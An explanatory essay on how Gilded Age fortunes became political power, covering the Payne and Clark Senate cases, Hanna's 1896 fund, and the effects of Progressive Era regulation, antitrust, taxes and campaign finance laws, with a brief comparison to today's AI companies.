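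The Senate's committee on elections split three ways. Its four Democrats wanted legal evidence that Payne had bribed someone himself or had known about the bribery, and found none. Three Republicans thought that bribery could invalidate an election without the candidate's knowledge if it had corrupted enough votes, but they also opposed an inquiry. The other two Republicans admitted that Ohio hadn't shown that bribes changed the result, but argued that the Senate should investigate for itself. On July 23, 1886, senators voted 44 to 17 to drop the matter, with 15 Republicans joining 29 Democrats. Payne served until his term ended in 1891.

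Ida Tarbell, Standard Oil's most famous critic, concedes in her history of the company (PageTutor's copy) that nobody ever proved that Standard Oil had contributed a cent or that anyone had bought the seat. In Observatory's copy of Tarbell's work, *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, Payne tells the Senate that the company had once been his enemy and that nobody had spent more than it did to defeat him in an earlier race for the House. The $100,000 figure is second-hand, and Oliver might have meant legitimate expenses. But the lack of proof doesn't clear Payne, because the Senate refused to investigate and he never asked for an inquiry that might have cleared him.

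If the story is true, one of Standard Oil's owners had spent $100,000 on one Senate vote out of 76 by 1884, when the company was 14 years old. Payne voted against the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, according to Surf Wiki, but the act passed anyway, and he was otherwise a reliable Democrat. No law can be traced to the alleged purchase. Payne may have been useful in less visible ways, or his son may simply have wanted his father to be a senator.

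### William Clark's seat in the Senate

William Clark came to Montana as a prospector in 1863 and became one of the richest men in America through copper, banking and trade. From 1888 he ran for national office but kept losing, mainly because Marcus Daly, who owned the rival Anaconda copper company, opposed him. *Copper kings, populists and log-rollers* (Schmidt, 1981) describes a legislative session in 1893 in which their feud became entangled with Clark's Senate campaign and a fight over where to put the state capital. Clark and Daly spent millions of dollars on politics between 1888 and 1900.

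Clark tried again in January 1899. As the session opened, a legislator named Fred Whiteside stood up with $30,000 in cash and said Clark's agents had offered it as bribes. A grand jury heard 44 witnesses and indicted nobody. The legislature then elected Clark with 54 votes, nine more than he needed.

Daly's side took the case to Washington, where a Senate committee heard testimony for 43 days. In April 1900 it unanimously found Clark's election void because of "briberies, attempted briberies, and corrupt practices by his agents". It also found that Clark had supplied about $139,000 for the campaign, although Montana law limited a candidate's own spending to $1,000, and had never filed the required accounts. The committee listed twelve legislators whose dealings looked suspicious. If all twelve voted for Clark and would have opposed him without payment, he would have fallen three votes short.

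This verdict is disputed. *An Unjust Legacy* (Pitts, 2006), a thesis written in Clark's defence, points out that no court ever convicted him and that Daly agreed to pay whatever the prosecution cost. One of Daly's lawyers admitted opening a letter in a locked hotel room and resealing it. The thesis also shows that the popular story of 47 votes bought for $431,000 comes from a journalist on Daly's side and has never been substantiated. These are good reasons to doubt the details, but they don't clear Clark, because the illegal spending is undisputed and the committee said it would have reached the same conclusion without Whiteside's evidence. Montana's Supreme Court had also disbarred Clark's campaign manager, John Wellcome, in 1899 for bribing legislators. Clark wrote to a friend that it "cannot be overlooked that money has been used improperly".

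Clark resigned on May 15, 1900, before the full Senate could vote. His allies had lured Montana's governor out of the state, and according to the Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 290*, the lieutenant governor then appointed Clark to the seat he had just vacated. The trick failed, but Daly died in November, and in January 1901 a new legislature elected Clark to a full term. He returned to the Senate less than a year after resigning and served until 1907.

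Payne's accusers never got an investigation in Washington. In the two cases that reached a damaging verdict, a rich man with a grievance supplied the evidence. Daly's money backed Clark's accusers, and McComb had expected a share of Crédit Mobilier's profits. This check on wealth depends on the rich being divided, and it would be weaker if a few allied owners held most of the money.

It isn't clear why Clark wanted the seat. Pitts thinks such men mostly sought prestige. But Clark had also held public power long before 1899, as president of Montana's constitutional conventions of 1884 and 1889, according to Voteview's *CLARK, William Andrews (1839-1925)*. His fortune may have influenced the new state's rules a decade before it got him into the Senate.

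### Mark Hanna and the election of 1896

By 1896, businessmen had found a way to influence a national election. That year, the Democrats nominated Bryan for president on a promise of free silver, which meant minting unlimited silver coins. Bankers were horrified because the extra money would raise prices, helping indebted farmers and hurting their lenders.

Mark Hanna, who managed the campaign of the Republican candidate, William McKinley, knew how to use their fear. A Cleveland industrialist, he had already spent $100,000 of his own money to secure McKinley's nomination, according to Rich (1996). He became chairman of the Republican National Committee, but at first Wall Street gave him very little. On August 15 he ran into the railroad magnate James J. Hill in New York and talked of quitting. Hill took him around the financial district for five days, and they raised enough for the committee's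 immediate needs.

Hanna then turned donations into something like a tax. By Croly's account, he assessed banks at a quarter of one per cent of their capital, and most of them paid. Bryan's newspaper, The Commoner, gave the same rate in *How The Banks Filled Hanna's War Chest In 1896* (1906), but applied it to capital and surplus together and reported that the Republicans collected it twice. A bank with $1 million in capital and surplus would have owed $2,500 each time. Croly admired Hanna and The Commoner detested him, so their agreement on the rate is fairly convincing. Life insurance companies also gave generously, and Standard Oil gave $250,000.

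The total is more disputed. *Political Realignment in the Election of 1896*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, puts it at about $16 million, and Teaching Cleveland reports estimates from $3.5 million to $10 million. Croly, citing the committee's audited accounts, gives slightly less than $3.5 million, compared with about $1.5 million in 1892. Croly was a friendly biographer with a motive to choose a low figure, and he made at least one arithmetic error. He reports that $1.97 million went to the Chicago office, but the two amounts he lists, $335,000 and $1,565,000, add up to $1.9 million. Still, of these totals, only his is based on accounts. It covers the national committee alone, so it leaves out money that state parties raised for themselves and the cheap fares that railroads offered to people visiting McKinley at home. About $3.5 million is therefore the best figure for Hanna's fund, and the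 whole Republican effort cost more. Standard Oil's gift was about 7% of the fund.

Hanna spent most of the money on persuasion. His offices sent out roughly 120 million documents in at least ten languages and supplied weekly columns to country newspapers. The Chicago office spent $472,000 on printing and gave $903,000 to state committees, which canvassed and got supporters to the polls.

McKinley won, and Croly believed that he might have lost without the campaign. His best evidence is from Iowa, where a canvass in early September pointed to a majority for Bryan. The Republicans then sent speakers and pamphlets into every town, and by October another canvass showed the state safe for McKinley. But they left no comparable state alone, so it is unclear how many Iowans the campaign persuaded. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway, since Croly himself thought that the first enthusiasm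 for Bryan was wearing off and that factory workers had little to gain from cheap money.

The donors got much of what they wanted. Congress raised tariffs in July 1897 and put the gold standard into law in March 1900. Republicans had favoured protective tariffs for decades, so the money can't have created that policy, but it may well have determined whether the party could enact it. Hanna was appointed to the Senate in 1897. The party used the same methods in 1900, spending several million dollars on 125 million documents, according to the Miller Center's *William McKinley*.

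### How long it took

Gilded Age fortunes were often slow to become political power. Standard Oil was 14 years old when Payne won his seat and 26 when it helped pay for McKinley's campaign. Clark reached the Senate 36 years after he arrived in Montana. But once serious political spending began, results could come very quickly. McKinley won the presidency less than three months after Hanna began raising money on Wall Street, and the tariff followed in less than a year. Great wealth can have little effect on national politics for decades and then a large effect within months, once its owners feel threatened and someone organises them. AI companies that are already rich resemble the bankers of 1896 more than they resemble Clark in his first campaign, so the short lags are probably a better guide to how quickly they could gain political power.

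The dates show how quickly money could become political power under favourable conditions, but we can't infer from these cases how long it usually took or how often attempts succeeded. Historians know about them only because partners quarrelled, a rival paid for detectives, or someone kept letters and accounts. Clark's long run of defeats suggests that failure was common, and Sam Ward's spotless record suggests that many successes went unnoticed.

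Proof that money changed hands is also much easier to find than proof that it had an effect. Ames certainly sold shares cheaply, but nobody has shown that this changed any votes. Hanna certainly raised millions, but nobody knows how many voters he won over. The last column of the table lists the step with the weakest evidence in each case.

| Case | Gain | Lag from the fortune or industry | Lag from the first serious spending | How long it lasted | Weakest link |
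|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific and Crédit Mobilier | Land and loans in 1862 and 1864; friends in Congress from December 1867 | None for the grants, which came before the fortune; 4 months from the main contract to the share sales | Not known for the grants | Nearly 5 years from the share sales to exposure | No proof that the shares changed any official act |
| Huntington against Scott | Scott's railroad gets no federal subsidy in the 1870s | Up to about 10 years from the completion of the Central Pacific in 1869 | A few years | Permanent | Subsidies were already unpopular |
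| Henry Payne | A Senate seat, won in January 1884 | 14 years from the founding of Standard Oil | Not known | One term, 1885–1891 | No proof of bribery, and no law traced to the seat |
| William Clark | A Senate seat, won in January 1899 | 36 years from his arrival in Montana | 11 years from his first campaign | 5 months, then a full term from 1901 to 1907 | No court convicted Clark himself |
| Hanna's fund | McKinley's election in November 1896; the tariff of 1897; the gold standard law of 1900 | 26 years from the founding of Standard Oil, one of the donors | Under 3 months to the election, 11 months to the tariff | High tariffs until 1913, the gold standard until 1933 | McKinley might have won with less money |

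## Regulation, antitrust and income tax: what they did to the power of great fortunes

Congress had acted against great wealth well before Hanna raised his fund. It passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, the Sherman Act in 1890 and an income tax in 1894. But by the end of 1897 the Supreme Court had struck down the tax and left the other two laws much weaker than their supporters had wanted. The government gained working versions of all three between 1904 and 1913. They changed what companies could do, but for many years they had little effect on how much the richest people owned.

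### Railroad rates

Several railroads usually competed between large cities, which kept rates low. Shippers at a mine or in a farm town with only one railroad often paid more to send goods part of the way along a line than others paid for the whole distance. Big customers such as Standard Oil could also demand secret refunds, called rebates, that their smaller rivals didn't get.

*Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994) dates Congress's first recorded vote on regulating railroads to 1874, although people had complained about rates since the 1850s. The House voted 121 to 115 for a bill to create a board that would set maximum rates. The Senate, where Republicans outnumbered Democrats 54 to 19, never debated it. A Pittsburgh congressman then introduced a different bill on behalf of independent oil refiners whom Rockefeller's Standard Oil was squeezing. John Reagan, a Texas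 Democrat, took over a later version and promoted it for most of a decade. One of the first federal attempts to restrain Rockefeller therefore came from competitors defending their own businesses.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned rebates, pools in which competing railroads shared their revenue, and charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency.

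The commission couldn't enforce its own orders. It had to ask a federal court for an injunction. The railroad could then produce evidence that the commission had never seen, as Merrill explains in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* (2011). Judges in effect tried the case again, and the average case took four years. In 1897 the Supreme Court approved this practice and, in a separate case, denied the commission the power to set future rates. Justice John Harlan complained in dissent that the Court had gone far towards making the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes". Railroads won fifteen of sixteen Supreme Court cases about the commission's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

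The commission and Congress share the blame with the courts. In its first few years the commission usually sided with the railroads and approved many exemptions from the short-haul rule. Congress had chosen to make the commission's orders depend on the courts, and it took nine years after the 1897 rulings to repair the law. Both sides agreed that the system was broken, but the railroads wanted Congress to legalise pools and create a specialised court, while the allies of small shippers wanted to give the commission more power and judges less.

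The Hepburn Act of 1906 mostly gave the shippers what they wanted. The commission could now set maximum rates, and its orders took effect after thirty days unless a court suspended them. Railroads, which had gained from every month of delay, now had to persuade a judge to act quickly. Judges could still have retried every case, but between 1907 and 1910 the Supreme Court largely stopped second-guessing the commission's findings. Merrill connects this change to public anger at the courts.

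In 1911, the commission refused the railroads a general rate increase, using further powers Congress had given it the year before. The refusal is good evidence that the law had begun to work, since the railroads badly wanted the money.

### The break-up of Standard Oil

The Sherman Act outlawed monopolisation and agreements that restrained trade. Its first big test concerned the American Sugar Refining Company, which had bought rivals until it controlled about 98% of US sugar refining. In *United States v. E. C. Knight* (1895), the Supreme Court let the purchases stand, reasoning that refining sugar was manufacturing and the act covered only commerce between states.

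Over the next few years, the Court did apply the act to separate companies that fixed prices together. This gave rivals a reason to merge, since fixing prices together was illegal but merging apparently was not. Leonard (2015), in *Progressive Era Origins of the Regulatory State and the Economist as Expert*, reports that about 1,800 industrial firms merged into 170 between 1895 and 1904. Nearly half of the new companies controlled more than 70% of their industries. The depression of the 1890s also contributed to the mergers by making price competition very painful. Still, a law against monopoly probably encouraged some of the largest mergers in American history. Courts also used the act against labour, and in 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a hatters' union that had organised a boycott.

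The government won its first major break-up in 1904, against a holding company that combined competing railroads in the Northwest. One of the company's founders was James J. Hill, who had taken Hanna around Wall Street in 1896. The government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the company to split up in May 1911, 41 years after its founding and 21 years after the Sherman Act became law.

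The break-up made Rockefeller richer. Standard Oil was split into 34 companies, and each shareholder received a proportional stake in all of them. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, so he now owned about a quarter of each new company. Some of their share prices more than doubled in 1912, partly because investors could now see what the separate businesses earned and partly because Americans were buying cars, which increased demand for petrol. The ruling didn't cause that increase, but it didn't stop Rockefeller from profiting from it.

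The political effect of the breakup is harder to judge. In Acemoglu and Robinson's contest model, a few owners with a lot at stake are dangerous because each has a strong reason to pay for influence. Splitting up a company while its shareholders stay the same weakens that reason only if competition then reduces the profits they have to defend. Standard Oil's successors were slow to compete with each other. Outside rivals such as Gulf and Texaco, which had grown up on new oil fields in Texas, did more to increase competition, and Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to about 65% by the time the Court ruled.

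Rockefeller's personal fortune eventually shrank because he gave it away. He donated roughly half a billion dollars to philanthropy during his life and passed several hundred million more to his son, mostly between 1917 and 1922. He left an estate of only about $26 million when he died in 1937. Congress had taxed estates since 1916 but did not tax gifts when he made these transfers, so the largest inheritance in the country went almost entirely untaxed.

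### The income tax and the estate tax

The income tax of 1894 lasted less than a year. In *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Company*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a tax on income from property, such as rents and dividends, was a "direct" tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states in proportion to population. If two states had the same population but one had half as much taxable income, taxpayers in the poorer state would have had to pay twice the rate, which made an income tax unworkable. The Court had upheld the Civil War income tax in 1881, so few lawyers would have predicted that opponents of the 1894 tax would win.

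Nobody has shown that money influenced the Supreme Court justices. But opponents of the income tax who had lost the political argument could use their wealth to hire excellent lawyers and argue against it again in court. One of these lawyers, Joseph Choate, told the Court that the tax was communistic.

In 1909, progressive Republicans and Democrats tried to pass a new income tax and dare the Court to strike it down again. Nelson Aldrich, the Republican leader in the Senate, opposed the tax and blocked the bill by offering a constitutional amendment instead. He expected too few states to ratify the amendment, but enough had done so by February 1913.

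Tax rates were low at first. The 1913 income tax took 1% of most taxable incomes and 7% of income above $500,000. If Rockefeller's $900 million earned 5% a year, he would have owed about $3 million on an income of $45 million, or about 0.3% of his fortune. The estate tax of 1916 began with a top rate of 10%. Then the United States entered the First World War, and by 1918 the top income tax rate was 77%. Supporters of the increase argued that a government that conscripted men should conscript wealth too. After the war, Congress cut the top rate, which fell to 25% by 1925.

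### How much of the delay the courts caused

Measuring each reform's lag requires judging which demand was the first serious one and when the law began to work. The table includes the Pure Food and Drug Act for comparison.

| Reform | First serious demand | First law | Working law | Lag | Years after an adverse Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad regulation | 1874, first vote in the House | 1887 | 1906 | 32 years | 9 |
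| Antitrust | 1884, the Anti-Monopoly Party runs a candidate for president | 1890 | 1904 | 20 years | 9 |
| Income tax | 1880, Greenback Party platform | 1894 | 1913 | 33 years | 18 |
| Estate tax | 1906, Theodore Roosevelt proposes one | 1916 | 1916 | 10 years | 0 |
| Food and drugs | 1890, first major Senate bill | 1906 | 1906, in part | 16 years | 0 |

The years after adverse rulings make up 36 of the 85 years that the first three reforms took, or about two-fifths. This count probably understates how long the courts delayed railroad regulation, because lower courts had weakened the commission from the beginning. It overstates their delay of the income tax, because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress from 1895 to 1911 and most of their leaders wouldn't have passed one even if the Court had allowed it. It also overstates their delay of antitrust, since presidents before Roosevelt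 brought few cases against large companies. For Standard Oil itself, the lag was 27 years.

The courts were not the only cause of delay. In 1900 the Supreme Court upheld a temporary inheritance tax that Congress had passed to pay for the war with Spain, but Congress repealed it two years later. Reforms would have come sooner without the courts, but reformers would still have waited a long time.

### Did business shape the rules to suit itself?

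The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in the 1960s that Progressive regulation was a victory for big business. On Kolko's account, railroads wanted the government to stabilise rates because their rate-fixing pools kept collapsing, as each member was tempted to cheat by cutting prices. The economist George Stigler turned the idea into a general theory in 1971. A regulated industry has a few firms that each stand to gain a lot and many customers who each lose only a little, so the firms organise, offer politicians votes and money, and obtain rules that keep out competitors. If Kolko and Stigler were right, these countermeasures were another way of converting wealth into political power.

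Poole and Rosenthal tested how far local economic interests explained votes in Congress. They placed each member on a two-dimensional map based on his votes on all subjects, then checked how well his position predicted his votes on railroads. The most important choice came in July 1886, between Reagan's strict House bill and a milder Senate bill that relied on a commission. Measures of local interests, such as the value of farmland and the return on railroad investment, correctly classified the votes of 81% of House members, compared with 90% for members' positions on the map and 56% for guessing that everyone voted with the majority.

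Most congressmen therefore belonged to one of two stable groups, one hostile to eastern business and one friendly to it, and were not just following their districts' interests in railroad rates. The same groups also fought over silver and gold. This counts against the crudest version of capture, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, in which congressmen consistently sided with business because businessmen had helped to put them in office.

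The final compromise also gave each side something. The railroads' allies got a commission that could grant exceptions, which they preferred to strict rules that shippers could enforce in court. Reagan got his ban on pooling, the railroads' main method of fixing prices. An industry that had captured Congress would probably have blocked that ban.

Reagan's coalition had an ugly side. In December 1884 James O'Hara, a black Republican from North Carolina, proposed a ban on racial discrimination in passenger trains. The House adopted it, and southern Democrats, who were the core of the campaign against the railroads, might have abandoned the whole bill. Reagan's side rescued it with an amendment that allowed "separate but equal" facilities, which passed by 132 votes to 124. (The Senate later removed this language.)

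To find out who gained from the law, which votes can't show, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) looked at share prices in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Investors should have bid up the shares of companies they expected to benefit. The study compared monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 with the returns expected from general market and economic conditions, and looked for unusual gains in two periods. The first was October and November 1886, after the Supreme Court's *Wabash* decision had stopped states from regulating traffic that crossed their borders, which made a federal law more likely. The second was April and May 1887, when the new commission was deciding how strictly to apply the short-haul rule.

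Coal companies, which shipped mostly over short distances, gained 15.8% in total. Southern railroads gained 13.1%, and those running between Chicago and the East Coast gained 11.0%. Three other groups of railroads gained between 2% and 5%, which could easily have been chance. By a crude calculation, the law added $461 million to the value of the railroads.

Railroads and their customers could both gain because a railroad could obey the short-haul rule in two ways. It could lower its short-haul rates, which helped the coal companies, or raise its long-haul rates. A railroad could not easily do the latter while its rivals kept their rates low, but the rule pushed all of them toward higher long-haul rates, which long-haul shippers paid for. Railroads gained most where they had monopolies over local traffic, and those with weak cartels gained no more than others. Gilligan and colleagues therefore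 reject Kolko's claim that the purpose was to prop up cartels.

Their test has a serious flaw. *Wabash* also freed railroads from state laws, which would have raised their share prices even if nobody expected Congress to act. Poole and Rosenthal, following Kolko on this point, think Congress was already determined to pass something before the decision. The gains of late 1886 may therefore reflect the end of state regulation more than the approach of federal regulation. This problem doesn't affect the gains of spring 1887. Railroads between Chicago and the East Coast made most of their gain then, 7.7% out of 11.0%, but southern railroads made only 3.1% out of 13.1%. The act probably helped the eastern lines and did the others little harm.

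In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006), Law and Libecap tested the capture theory against two others using the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which restricted the sale of adulterated and mislabelled products. On the public interest theory, the law addressed a real problem, because buyers couldn't tell what was in their food. On the third theory, officials who wanted more power and journalists who wanted more readers frightened the public into demanding the law. They found some support for all three theories.

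Producers tried to use the law against each other. Makers of traditional "straight" whiskey wanted rules that would embarrass the makers of cheaper blends, and makers of cream of tartar baking powder wanted the same for their rivals. For years these quarrels helped to prevent any law from passing. In March 1903, only 32% of senators voted to consider a bill. Senators from states that made straight whiskey were about 42 percentage points more likely to support it than otherwise similar senators, while those from states with large patent medicine industries tended to oppose it.

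Late in 1905, *Collier's* magazine revealed how much alcohol and opium were in patent medicines, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* soon described what went into sausages. In February 1906, 71% of senators voted for a very similar bill. Senators from straight whiskey states were still unusually likely to support it, but the patent medicine industry no longer had a measurable effect on the vote. Support was now stronger where the Women's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group, collected more dues. Law and Libecap conclude that journalism ended the deadlock by making opposition politically risky.

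The historical evidence for this argument is stronger than the statistical evidence. There were only two votes to compare, and the first was about procedure. Given the reported margins of error, neither the weakening of the patent medicine industry nor the strengthening of the temperance movement is clearly larger than chance could produce.

The capture theory fits what happened after 1906 less well. The chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, tried to enforce the law in favour of straight whiskey, but he resigned, and his successors didn't share his loyalty. The producers who had lobbied for the law didn't get the lasting advantage they expected. Neither did consumers, because a 1912 amendment required the government to prove fraud, and patent medicine makers mostly escaped the law. The clearest winner was Wiley's bureau, which became the Food and Drug Administration, but even it stayed small until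 the late 1930s.

Hovenkamp (2017), in *Appraising the Progressive State*, replies more broadly that the regulatory state that grew out of this period has outperformed more laissez-faire alternatives on every economic measure, and asks how a system so prone to capture could have done so well. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because growth has many causes and a country can prosper while some of its agencies serve the industries they regulate. He argues more convincingly that critics often identify capture by treating the unregulated market as the public interest, so any departure from it looks like a favour to somebody. Special interests can also capture a government by keeping it from acting, and the Constitution makes this easier because a bill must pass many stages and its opponents can block it at any of them. A list of captured regulations would therefore miss cases like the railroad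 bill that the Senate ignored in 1874.

Kolko and Stigler were right that businesses helped to write these laws, but less right about who won, because the businesses wanted different things and often couldn't control the agencies afterwards. Businesses can also capture an agency later. By the 1930s the Interstate Commerce Commission was protecting railroads and established trucking companies from new competitors, and it continued to do so for decades.

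### When the largest fortunes lost ground

The Progressive laws were all in force by 1916, but the richest 1% of Americans held their largest share of wealth in 1929. The economists Wojciech Kopczuk and Emmanuel Saez estimated in 2004, using estate tax returns, that this group owned close to 40% of wealth in the early decades of the twentieth century and between 20% and 25% towards its end. (The figure of nearly 50% for 1929 comes from a different method.) Almost all of the fall happened between the start of the Great Depression and the end of the Second World War, and was concentrated in the richest 0.1%.

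Great fortunes first shrank because of the stock market crash, not reform. Share prices dropped by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, and the rich owned most of the shares. Congress then raised the top income tax rate to 63% in 1932, 79% in 1936 and 94% in 1944, and by 1941 the top estate tax rate was 77%. The Second World War also brought full employment and controls on prices and profits, while unions, protected by New Deal laws, grew quickly.

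These causes followed one another so closely that no one can cleanly separate their effects. Stock prices regained their 1929 level in 1954, but the richest 1%'s share of wealth stayed low for another generation. If the crash alone had shrunk the old fortunes, they would probably have recovered with the market. High taxes are the most plausible reason they didn't, although the spread of home ownership and pensions also gave other people more wealth.

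At their original rates, the Progressive tax laws had almost no direct effect on top fortunes. Their indirect effect was large because the amendment of 1913 settled whether a federal income tax was constitutional. Opponents had delayed a 2% tax for 18 years, but after the amendment Congress raised the top rate from 7% to 77% within five years because it needed money and soldiers for a war.

### The present case for competition policy

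The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz thinks a similar change of course is overdue. In a March 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, he argues that competition in technology usually produces one or two winners, who then protect their position by buying rivals and accumulating patents. The profits go mainly to founders and early investors, which is how a person can become a billionaire within a few years, far faster than by ordinary saving. The winners then spend on lobbying and campaigns, and inequality turns other citizens against democracy.

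Kurz estimates that monopoly profits reached 31% of corporate income in the first Gilded Age and have reached about 25% in a second one that began in 1981. He credits Theodore Roosevelt's antitrust enforcement and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal with the period of shared prosperity in between. He wants better public data on monopoly profits and new restraints on market power.

Kurz's critics mainly object that large profits may be the reward for making something better. Kurz counts only tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment, as a firm's capital, and treats most of the remaining value of its shares as monopoly wealth. By this method, monopoly wealth was 75% of the value of the American stock market in 2019. But software, research and a well-run organisation are expensive to build, and most attempts fail. Some of what Kurz calls monopoly profit must be an ordinary return on these investments,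 and a policy that took it away would discourage innovation.

This objection weakens Kurz's economics more than his argument about democracy, because a billion dollars buys the same amount of lobbying whether its owner earned it by inventing a good product or by crushing a competitor. A bigger problem is that he gives antitrust much of the credit for a levelling that began only after the crash of 1929. Breaking up Standard Oil left Rockefeller's fortune intact, and there is little reason to think that breaking up a technology company would reduce its founder's.

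Preventing mergers is more promising because it keeps other wealthy people with opposing interests in business. Oil refiners could take their complaint to Congress in the 1870s because Standard Oil hadn't yet bought them out.

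## Limits on party patronage and corporate donations: studies of their effects

Railroad regulation, antitrust law and the income tax restrained rich people in business. Other reforms dealt with politics directly by changing who could work for the government and who could pay for election campaigns. Parties still needed money, so a law that cut off one source tended to make them more dependent on the others.

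### The Pendleton Act and the end of party dues

For most of the nineteenth century, American parties raised much of their money from government employees. The party in power gave jobs to its supporters, who worked on its campaigns and paid it part of their salaries. Anyone who refused to pay these assessments risked losing the job. *Chester Arthur's Ghost* (Gaughan, 2020) reports that the 557 employees of the Port of New York paid the Democrats $6,817.50 a month in 1853, or about $12 each. During the Civil War, Republican officeholders usually paid 5% of their salaries. Assessments made up 75% of all campaign contributions before 1883, according to Milestone Documents' *Pendleton Act*.

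Patronage had some democratic merits. It brought working-class people into government and gave thousands of party workers a strong reason to get voters to the polls. But it also produced many idle and incompetent officials. Reform suddenly became popular after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881. Republicans also backed it because they expected to lose the presidency in 1884 and wanted to protect their appointees from dismissal.

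The Pendleton Act of January 1883 banned assessments on all federal employees. It also required competitive examinations for about 10% of federal jobs and let presidents add more. Benjamin Harrison extended the rules to post offices in 556 more cities in 1893, shortly after he lost re-election. By 1921 the rules covered 80% of the federal civilian workforce.

Gaughan argues that the act shifted the financing of elections to corporations and wealthy donors, beginning a new and more controversial era. The political scientist Thomas Mann likewise writes in *Report of Thomas E. Mann*, an expert report on campaign finance law, that parties soon turned to business and that corporations were providing most of the money by 1896. The legal scholars Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan made the point more generally in 1999, arguing that political money, like water, has to go somewhere.

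They are right about the order of events, but the loss of assessments can explain only a small part of the growth in corporate money. The Republican National Committee spent a little over $400,000 in 1884. If assessments would otherwise have supplied 75% of that, it had to find about $300,000 elsewhere. Hanna's fund in 1896 was about $3.5 million, more than ten times that shortfall. This comparison is rough because it leaves out state parties, but they could still assess state and city employees, whom the federal law didn't protect. Companies had also grown much larger by 1896, and free silver frightened the bankers, so Hanna would probably have raised a fortune from them even if federal employees had still been paying assessments.

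The Pendleton Act's larger effect may have been to change whom the parties had to please. Assessments were in effect a tax on public salaries, and they gave parties an income that didn't depend on the rich. A postmaster who paid his assessment mostly wanted to keep his job, while a railroad that donated wanted a say in railroad policy. By taking away much of the income from assessments, the act reduced one kind of corruption but probably made it somewhat easier to turn private wealth into political power.

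### What happened in the post offices and customs houses

Economists have been able to measure the effects of the examinations because some places started them years before others. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studies the mail in 2,319 cities. The first reform, in 1883, covered the 23 cities whose post offices had at least 50 employees, and Harrison's order added most of the other reformed offices ten years later. The study compares the change in each reformed office with the change over the same years in offices not yet reformed.

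Reformed offices made 15% to 20% fewer delivery errors. The error counts are unusually trustworthy because railway mail clerks, who worked for a different branch of the postal service, recorded them. Errors had followed similar trends in both groups of cities before the reforms, and the results look much the same for 1883 and 1893. In cities with free home delivery, each carrier also handled 8% to 10% more mail.

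Under the rules, fewer people lost their jobs in presidential election years, and performance improved most in those years. Better recruits don't seem to have been the reason for the improvement. Five years after the rules took effect, patronage appointees still made up half the staff of the average reformed office, and the new employees had similar backgrounds to the old ones.

The reform did less for the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, compared the 11 customs districts that had to use examinations with smaller districts that didn't. New employees in the examined positions were 9 percentage points more likely to have held a professional job before, and staff turnover over two years fell by 27%. Yet the districts collected no more revenue for each dollar they spent. One reason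 may be that jobs paying less than $900 a year were exempt from the examinations. The share of employees in such jobs nearly doubled, apparently because politicians used them for patronage appointments instead.

The customs result is more relevant to the power of wealth, because importers had money to gain from a corrupt or ignorant inspector. In 1877 an official inquiry into the port of New York attributed the loss of up to 40% of the port's revenue to errors and fraud. If the examinations had stopped this, revenue should have risen noticeably. But with only 11 reformed districts, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and Aneja and Xu point out that an effect as large as the one they found would fall within the study's margin of error.

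Neither study can measure the effect of the ban on assessments, because it applied to every federal employee from the start, leaving no group without the ban to compare them with. The closest evidence on political power comes from newspapers, many of which depended on local parties. In reformed cities, partisan papers declined and independent ones gained readers, which suggests that the local parties had become weaker. We can't tell from this whether rich people also lost political power.

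### The insurance inquiry and the Tillman Act

Attempts to keep corporate money out of politics began in the 1890s. The lawyer Elihu Root proposed a ban for New York in 1894, and four states passed bans in 1897, the year after Hanna's large fundraising campaign. Congress passed none for another decade. In 1904 the Democratic presidential candidate, Alton Parker, accused Theodore Roosevelt of taking large donations from companies that wanted influence. Roosevelt denied the charge and won easily.

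The evidence came out the next year because the managers and owners of Equitable Life, a large insurance company, had quarrelled over who should control it. The scandal led New York's legislature to investigate the whole industry. The investigation's lawyer, Charles Evans Hughes, questioned George Perkins, who was both a vice-president of New York Life and a partner of J. P. Morgan. Perkins admitted that New York Life had given nearly $50,000 to Roosevelt's campaign. The company had made similar gifts in 1896 and 1900.

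Insurance companies held the savings of ordinary families, including many Democrats, who now learned that their money had paid for Republican campaigns. That was much easier to resent than a rich man spending his own money. Roosevelt asked Congress for reform in 1905 and 1906, and the Tillman Act, which banned corporations and national banks from contributing to federal election campaigns, became law in January 1907. Its sponsor, Senator Benjamin Tillman of South Carolina, had himself helped to take the vote away from black citizens in his state.

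Some companies had reason to welcome the law. The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff has argued that it protected them from politicians who demanded contributions, much as the Pendleton Act protected clerks. His argument fits the behaviour of the corporations that had paid both parties' machines in the hope of being left alone.

The federal law, the Tillman Act, came 13 years after Root's proposal, a shorter lag than for railroad regulation or the income tax. But the act barely worked. A company faced a fine of up to $5,000, and its officers could go to prison, but Congress gave no agency the job of looking for violations. The act also let company owners give as much of their own money as they liked. An executive could make a personal donation and have his company pay him back with a bonus, which was illegal but hard to detect.

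### Disclosure without enforcement

A 1910 law required party committees that worked in more than one state to publish their accounts after House elections. In 1911 Congress extended the law to Senate campaigns, required reports before the election as well, and limited candidates' spending to $5,000 for the House and $10,000 for the Senate. A 1925 law raised some of the limits. Mann judges that Congress failed each time to provide effective enforcement or to close obvious loopholes.

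Under the 1925 law, a candidate had to count only the money spent with his knowledge and consent. Many candidates therefore avoided learning what their supporters spent. The supporters formed committees to do the spending, and a committee that worked in only one state often didn't have to report at all. The officials who received the reports had no power to investigate them.

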